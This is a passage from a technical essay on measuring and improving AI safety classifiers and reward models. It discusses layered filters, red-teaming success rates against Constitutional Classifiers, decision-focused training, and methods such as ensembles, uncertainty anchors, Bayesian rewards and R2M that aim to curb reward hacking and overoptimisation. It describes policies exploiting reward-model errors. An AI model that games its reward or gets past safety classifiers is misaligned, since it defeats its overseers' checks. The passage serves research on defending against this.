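A classifier is usually one of several layers of protection, so its value depends on what the other layers miss. Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of the red-teaming prompts with different layers in place. The attacks succeeded 16 per cent of the time against a model without safety training and 14 per cent against one with it. Adding a classifier for requests reduced the success rate to 2 per cent, and adding another for replies reduced it to 0.5 per cent.

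Suppose a system blocks a request if either of two filters flags it, and the filters miss shares $m_1$ and $m_2$ of harmful requests. If their misses have a correlation of $\rho$, the share that both miss is

$$m_1m_2+\rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$$

If two filters each miss 10 per cent of harmful requests, together they miss 1 per cent when their misses are independent but 5.5 per cent when the correlation between their misses is 0.5. A second filter that misses 20 per cent, independently of the first, would be better than the correlated one because the pair would miss only 2 per cent. An operator should therefore test a new filter on the harmful requests that get past the existing layers. Similarly, the operator should count only the new filter's false blocks that the existing layers don't already cause.

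The production version of Constitutional Classifiers benefits from this effect. It combines a probe with a separate text classifier, and their scores on red-teaming conversations were less correlated than those of two text classifiers. The combination also stopped more attacks than a pair of text classifiers that used more compute. Cunningham and colleagues tuned the weight of each score on the test data, which inflates the results, but equal weights worked almost as well for the probe and text classifier.

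The probe, which is the system's first stage, checks all traffic and sends about 5.5 per cent of it to the second stage, which refuses fewer than 1 in 100 of those conversations. A false positive rate of 5 per cent is acceptable for the probe because it only passes conversations on, though it would be far too high for a filter that blocks requests. The probe's misses are more serious than its false positives because they never reach the second stage, where they could be corrected.

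The protected model is also a safeguard, so if it already refuses a request, blocking that request prevents no further harm. Some attacks also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks that reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74 per cent to 49 per cent and 32 per cent respectively. Testers should therefore count the harmful answers that reach the user and are good enough to be useful, as well as the requests that the classifier misses.

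A fault in a classifier can also overwhelm the human reviewers. If an update multiplied the flags by 15, reviewers who had barely kept up before could check only 7 per cent of them. The classifier might be catching more harmful requests, but most of those requests would be waiting for review.

### The case for keeping fit statistics

Red-teaming is expensive and slow. Anthropic paid participants $95,000 in the first bounty programme, which lasted two months, and $55,000 in prizes for the public challenge. The results are also noisy, as the intervals above show, and they are hard to repeat because testers learn and the rules change between rounds.

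Fit statistics are still useful for narrowing down the candidates. Cunningham and colleagues compared many probe designs on about 7,000 stored red-teaming conversations, because new red-teaming for each design would have been impractical. They used a threshold that refused 0.1 per cent of WildChat and measured how many attacks succeeded. This measure is much closer to the actual decision than AUROC, but the stored attacks were aimed at earlier systems. A new design may do better on them than on attacks aimed at itself, so the finalists still need red-teaming.

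### Before release and after each update

Before release, the operator can run the classifier in shadow mode, scoring live traffic without blocking any of it, as Cunningham and colleagues did for a month. This measures the real flag rate for each language and subject, and people can label a sample of the flagged requests to find out how many are harmless. The operator should then send labelled harmful requests through the whole system and record which layer, if any, stops each one. Red-teaming should also cover the whole system, including the software that delivers the replies, and involve both bounty hunters and experts with automated tools.

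The operator also needs a secure store of harmless prompts from real traffic, harmful prompts in each category, and every attack that has worked. Estimating a false positive rate of 1 per cent to within about a tenth of its value takes 10,000 harmless prompts, and estimating a rate of 0.05 per cent to the same relative precision takes 200,000.

After each update, the checks are:

1. Score the stored harmless prompts and compare the share above the threshold with the target.
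2. Score the stored harmful prompts separately for each category, even if the false positive rate hasn't changed. After the Qwen update in the table, that rate was steady but detection fell by almost 5 percentage points.
3. If the false positive rate has moved, choose a new threshold on half of the harmless prompts and check it on the other half. Then measure detection again, and retrain the classifier if it is now too low.
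4. Replay the stored attacks through the whole system, and commission new red-teaming after a major change.
5. Run the updated system in shadow mode for a short time to check the flag rate and the reviewers' workload.

These checks are also necessary after a change to the prompt format or the software that delivers replies, even if the classifier and the protected model stay the same.

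## Training for the decision instead of for fit

Better tests, thresholds and pilot runs leave the candidate models unchanged. A developer who trains the model can also change the training loss so that the remaining errors harm the decision less. In operations research, where planners use predictions to choose routes and investments, this is called *decision-focused learning*.

### A loss for the decision

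Elmachtoub and Grigas set out the best-known version in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"* (2017). A planner chooses a plan $w$ from a set $S$ and pays $c^\top w$, but has to choose before seeing the costs $c$. A model predicts the costs as $\hat c$, and the planner picks $w^*(\hat c)$, the plan that would be cheapest if the prediction were right. The decision loss is the regret of that choice:

$$\ell(\hat c,c)=c^\top w^*(\hat c)-c^\top w^*(c)$$

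Suppose a commuter chooses each day between a motorway and a back road. Traffic has five levels, all equally common. The motorway is 1 minute quicker at levels 0 to 3 and 10 minutes slower at level 4. The model has to be a straight line, so it can't match this pattern.

| Traffic level | True extra minutes on the motorway | Least-squares line | Decision-trained line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −3.2 | −17 |
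| 1 | −1 | −1.0 | −11.5 |
| 2 | −1 | 1.2 | −6 |
| 3 | −1 | 3.4 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 10 | 5.6 | 5 |
| Mean squared error | | 9.7 | 83.3 |
| Average minutes lost | | 0.4 | 0 |

A commuter who follows the least-squares line takes the back road at levels 2 and 3 and loses a minute each time. The other line fits the data far worse, but a commuter who follows it always takes the quicker road.

Ordinary training can't find that line by minimising the decision loss directly. Moving the least-squares line slightly changes none of the commuter's choices, so the loss stays at 0.4 and its gradient is zero. Where a choice does change, the loss jumps and has no gradient at all. Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore replace it with a convex surrogate, called SPO+:

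$$\ell_+(\hat c,c)=\max_{w\in S}\left\{(c-2\hat c)^\top w\right\}+2\hat c^\top w^*(c)-c^\top w^*(c)$$

The surrogate is never smaller than the decision loss, and it has a usable subgradient, $2\left(w^*(c)-w^*(2\hat c-c)\right)$. Computing it means solving the planning problem again at every training step. With two options whose true costs differ by $d$ and whose predicted costs differ by $\hat d$, the surrogate reduces to

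$$\max\{0,\ |d|-2\,\mathrm{sign}(d)\,\hat d\}$$

The loss is zero when the predicted difference has the right sign and is at least half the true size. The decision-trained line meets this condition at every traffic level, although it is wrong by 16 minutes at level 0.

Elmachtoub and Grigas tested the surrogate on simulated shortest-path and portfolio problems. They kept the model linear while making the true costs an increasingly nonlinear function of the inputs. The surrogate led to clearly better decisions when the costs were strongly nonlinear, but had little or no advantage when the linear model was correct.

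Ordinary fitting can even work better than training for the decision when the model is correct and there is plenty of data. *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2023) proves this for a broad class of problems, and proves the opposite for misspecified models. With a correct model, there is no need to accept errors in one place to reduce them in another, and ordinary fitting uses information that a decision loss ignores. In the commuter example, the surrogate scores predictions of −1 and −17 at level 0 as equally good.

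Large neural networks are flexible, which is a reason to favour ordinary fitting over training for the decision. But reward models are trained on limited data and then score answers unlike any in those data, so their scores can still be badly wrong where they affect the decision.

### Ensembles of reward models

Computing the decision loss requires the true value of every option, which nobody has for open-ended answers. When the decision is a PPO run, it would also require training a policy for every change to the reward model. The methods proposed for reward models are therefore indirect. Researchers make the scores more conservative or give the reward model more information, then check whether selection or training improves.

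Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. The seed set the initial values of the scoring layer and the order of the examples. They compared three ways of combining the scores $r_1,\ldots,r_k$: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement,

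$$\bar r-\lambda\cdot\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(r_i-\bar r)^2$$

Suppose three members give a flashy wrong answer scores of 9, 2 and 1, and a sound answer scores of 3, 4 and 3. The wrong answer has the higher average, 4.0 to 3.3, but the sound answer has the higher minimum, 3 to 1, and the higher penalised average with $\lambda=0.5$, 3.2 to −2.3.

Coste and colleagues followed the experimental design of Gao and colleagues, using a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. In half of the tests, they flipped 25 per cent of the labels to imitate human disagreement. In best-of-n with up to 12,500 answers, ensembles of 44-million-parameter members achieved up to about 30 per cent more gold reward than single members when the labels were clean, and about 75 per cent more when some were flipped. These percentages depend on where the gold scale has its zero, so the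 shape of the curves is better evidence. With flipped labels, the gold reward eventually fell when the ensemble's average score was used to choose answers, but not when either of the two cautious scores was used.

In PPO, the cautious scores reduced overoptimisation and, with a small KL coefficient of 0.01, prevented it. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered the gold reward considerably. Coste and colleagues also measured how much the ensemble members disagreed about the policy's answers. With flipped labels, disagreement grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the average score, but only about 20 per cent when training penalised disagreement. This suggests that policies trained on the average were exploiting errors that only some members made.

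Four members did noticeably better than three, but a fifth added little. Individual members were 60 to 75 per cent accurate on held-out pairs, but the main results don't include the accuracy of the combined scores, so they don't show whether fit also improved.

An ensemble can't detect an error that all its members make. If five members each independently overrate a bad answer 10 per cent of the time, all five do so once in 100,000 times. But if a flaw in their shared data makes every member overrate the same 2 per cent of bad answers, adding members can't reduce the ensemble's error rate below 2 per cent. Eisenstein and colleagues report such shared errors in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). Ensembles whose members differed in both pretraining and fine-tuning generalised better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and both beat single reward models. Neither kind eliminated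 reward hacking, because all the members shared some error patterns.

### Predicting uncertainty within one model

A single reward model can also estimate its own uncertainty, which avoids running several. Fang and colleagues start from a Gaussian reward model, which gives each answer a mean value $r$ and a standard deviation $s$. The probability that a labeller prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{r_1-r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}}\right)$$

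where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. Preference data alone can't determine these values, because multiplying every $r$ and $s$ by ten leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

The remedy is to add two coarse labels per answer, called anchors, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold $\tau_1$ and a high threshold $\tau_2$. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the normal quantiles of the two probabilities of exceeding them, then

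$$s=\frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2},\qquad r=\tau_1+s\,z_1$$

With thresholds of −1 and 1, an answer that has an 84 per cent chance of passing the first and a 16 per cent chance of passing the second has a score with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the chances are 69 and 31 per cent, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is 2. The training loss is the log loss on the preferences plus 0.1 times the log loss on the anchors. Instead of ranking answers by the mean, an operator can rank them by a low quantile, such as the 10th percentile, $r-1.28s$, where $r$ is the mean and $s$ is the standard deviation.

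Fang and colleagues tested this with a 1-billion-parameter policy and a 13-billion-parameter gold reward model. Given up to 64 answers to each of 500 prompts, the anchored models selected answers with higher gold reward than the baselines did, and lower quantiles worked better than higher ones. In PPO, gold reward stayed high with the anchored models but soon fell with the unanchored Gaussian model and with a Bradley-Terry model trained on majority votes. The paper shows the gold results only as curves, so the size of the gain is hard to state.

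The effect on fit was mixed. The models compared had 3 billion parameters and were trained on the same preference data as those in the gold-reward tests. One anchored version was 80.4 per cent accurate on *RewardBench*, compared with 71.7 per cent for ordinary Bradley-Terry, but it was slightly less accurate on the human preferences collected by Frick and colleagues, at 58.2 per cent compared with 59.3.

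It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from modelling uncertainty. The anchors came from large language models or another reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, which had 93.1 per cent accuracy on *RewardBench*. The baselines had none of this information, so the anchored models may have improved mainly by learning from stronger ones. Giving the baselines the same labels would separate the two explanations.

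### Sparse Bayesian rewards

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, target misleading features such as length. Their reward is a sum over 1,024 factors,

$$r(x,y)=\sum_k\theta_k(x,y)\,\Phi_k$$

where $\theta_k$ measures how strongly factor $k$ is present in the answer and $\Phi_k$ is the factor's weight, which is the same for every answer. None of these numbers can be negative, and the model treats them as random. The training loss is the Bradley-Terry loss plus a small multiple of the KL divergence between the model's distributions for $\theta$ and $\Phi$ and fixed prior distributions. The priors and the network's design favour solutions in which most factors are near zero. The hope is that a factor that responds to length will get a weight near zero.

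Fit improved along with resistance to overoptimisation. With 40,000 training pairs and a 2-billion-parameter model, accuracy on held-out pairs rose from 68.8 to 74.2 per cent, compared with 69.9 per cent for an averaged ensemble of three ordinary models. On a test whose rejected answers were deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.49 to 0.12.

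In best-of-n with up to 405 answers, the ordinary model assigned the highest proxy rewards to the answers it selected, but those answers had the lowest gold reward. The new model's selections had the highest gold reward. However, the gold reward model and the proxies were trained on the same preference dataset, so a bias in its labels could have affected both.

The PPO results are less convincing. Recomputing the average of the eight published benchmark scores gives a rise from 67.5 to 75.0 for a policy based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Two benchmarks account for 94 per cent of that rise. One is TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, where the score rose from 33 to 72 per cent. PPO on 20,000 prompts is unlikely to teach that many facts, so a change in how the policy formats its answers may be responsible. For a second policy, the average rose only from 62.1 to 62.3, and four of the five rival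 reward models produced a higher average.

Duan and colleagues also asked two experts to compare 50 pairs of answers from the trained and untrained versions of the Llama policy. One expert preferred the trained policy 25 times and the untrained one 10 times. The other's preferences split 26 to 21, which could easily be chance. Neither expert saw answers from a policy trained on an ordinary reward model, so the comparison can't show that training with the Bayesian model produces a better policy than training with an ordinary one.

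### Updating the reward model during training

A cautious reward model still becomes outdated as the policy changes. R2M (real-time aligned reward model), which Huang and colleagues proposed in 2026, updates part of the reward model after every policy update. A small attention module feeds the reward model the policy's hidden states, which are the internal numbers the policy computes for each answer. Only this module and the final scoring layer change, which keeps the extra computation low.

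The updates use no new human labels. For each prompt, the answer that the reward model scores highest becomes the chosen one, and the answer it scores lowest becomes the rejected one. The loss combines the Bradley-Terry loss on this pair, weighted 0.7, with an entropy term over the whole group of answers, weighted 0.3. The entropy term is meant to counter the low reward variance that slows late training. It standardises the scores first, so it can only favour a pattern in which one answer stands out from the rest, not a wider overall spread.

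Training a reward model on its own verdicts could reinforce its mistakes. If it overrates long answers, it will tend to label them as the chosen ones. Huang and colleagues found some evidence against this. Accuracy on the UltraFeedback test set rose from 72.3 per cent to 77.4 with one policy and 78.6 with another, and the policies' answers became shorter than under ordinary RLOO. Replacing the hidden states with random noise gave worse results than leaving the reward model unchanged, so the hidden states seem to carry useful information.

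The table shows win rates on two automatic evaluations. For the chat policies, the figures adjust for answer length.

| Policy | RLOO, fixed reward model | RLOO, only the scoring layer updated | RLOO with R2M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, chat | 21.9% | 23.2% | 24.8% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, chat | 28.4% | 31.0% | 34.5% |
| Pythia-2.8B, summaries | 75.3% | 66.9% | 81.6% |

Huang and colleagues don't report a gold reward during training, so their experiment shows that the final policies were better, but not directly that overoptimisation fell. The R2M policies also moved further from their starting point, and a comparison at equal KL divergence would show how much of the gain came from this extra movement.

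Accuracy rose in the Bayesian and R2M experiments, and on one of two tests for the anchored model, so a developer using an ordinary accuracy test would also have chosen most of the new models. These experiments therefore don't show that a developer should give up fit for better decisions, as the commuter did.

### Training classifiers for their costs

A safety classifier comes closer to the original setting, because an operator can write the two costs into the training loss. Cost-weighted log loss is

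$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[c_{\text{miss}}\,y_i\log p_i+c_{\text{block}}(1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\right]$$

For items with a true probability of harm $q$, the score that minimises this loss is

$$p=\frac{c_{\text{miss}}\,q}{c_{\text{miss}}\,q+c_{\text{block}}(1-q)}$$

If a miss is as bad as 100 false blocks, training can weight harmful examples 100 times as heavily as harmless ones. An item with a 1 per cent chance of being harmful then gets a score of about 50 per cent, so blocking items that score above 50 per cent reflects how much worse a miss is. But an ordinary calibrated classifier with its threshold at 1 per cent would make the same decisions, so weighting changes nothing important if the model is flexible enough and has ample data.

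Weighting matters when the model can't learn everything. Suppose a very small model can learn only one of two signals, one that flags the same requests as classifier A in the million-request example and one that flags the same requests as classifier B. Both totals below are in thousands, with a loss of 1 for each false block.

| Cost of a miss | Weighted log loss, A | Weighted log loss, B | Actual cost, A | Actual cost, B |
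|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 175 | 125 | 41 | 55 |
| 200 | 291 | 178 | 81 | 60 |

Even with the right costs, the weighted loss only approximates the decision. If the cost of a miss is 200, training would correctly select B. If it is 100, training would still select B, although A leads to the lower actual cost. A leaves 400 harmful requests among the ordinary ones, and the model gives them such a low probability of harm that each adds about 3.3 times the cost of a miss to the weighted log loss.

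The SPO+ surrogate doesn't solve this. Its theoretical guarantee assumes that costs vary symmetrically around their average, but a filter's costs don't. Minimising the surrogate would lead a flexible classifier to block only items that are more likely than not to be harmful, no matter how bad a miss would be.

Changing the mix of training examples has much the same effect as weighting. In *TWGuard*, training on a balanced mix amounted to weighting each unsafe prompt about 13 times as heavily and produced a few more false positives, as one would expect.

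An operator with a strict limit on false positives can train for partial AUROC instead. The loss compares harmful items only with the highest-scoring harmless ones. For a limit of $\alpha$, with $H$ as the set of harmful items and $T_\alpha$ as the top share $\alpha$ of harmless items, one version is

$$\frac{1}{|H|\,|T_\alpha|}\sum_{i\in H}\sum_{j\in T_\alpha}\log\left(1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}\right)$$

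This is the Bradley-Terry loss on selected pairs. The set $T_\alpha$ changes with the scores, which makes optimisation harder. *A Structural SVM Based Approach for Optimizing Partial AUC* (Narasimhan and Agarwal, 2013) gives an efficient method for support vector machines, an older kind of classifier.

Strict limits on the false-positive rate leave few harmless examples to learn from. With 25,000 harmless items and a limit of 0.1 per cent, only 25 of those items affect the loss at any moment. If labellers wrongly marked 25 harmful items as harmless, those could make up all 25, and training would lower the scores of real attacks. People should therefore recheck the highest-scoring items labelled harmless before training starts.

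### Objections to training for one decision

A model trained for one decision may be poor at another. Suppose the motorway in the commuter example now has a toll that the commuter considers as bad as 3 extra minutes. The back road is then better at every traffic level. With the decision-trained line, the commuter still takes the motorway at levels 0 to 2 and loses an average of 1.2 minutes. With the least-squares line, the commuter makes this mistake only at level 0 and loses an average of 0.4 minutes. Similarly, a classifier trained for a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent could perform poorly if an operator later used it as a first stage that passes 5 per cent of traffic to a second classifier.

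Decision-focused training also requires an operator to decide in advance how many false blocks are as bad as one miss. If the operator trains a small model with that number set to 100 and later changes it to 200, the model may have to learn a different signal, which means retraining. An ordinary classifier needs only a new threshold, though its errors may then fall where they do more harm. For reward models, the penalty on disagreement and the choice of quantile play a similar role to this number, but an operator can change both without retraining.

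There is little evidence that people would prefer the results. Coste and colleagues and Fang and colleagues measured success with another reward model, which may make the same errors as the new models, and Huang and colleagues relied on automatic evaluations. The only human judgements came from the two experts who compared 50 pairs.

Developers can test a cost-weighted classifier fairly easily by training an ordinary one on the same labels and comparing their cost-weighted errors on held-out data. To run the equivalent test on a reward model, they would train two policies, one with that reward model and one with an ordinary one, using the same labels, algorithm and compute, and have people compare the policies' answers.
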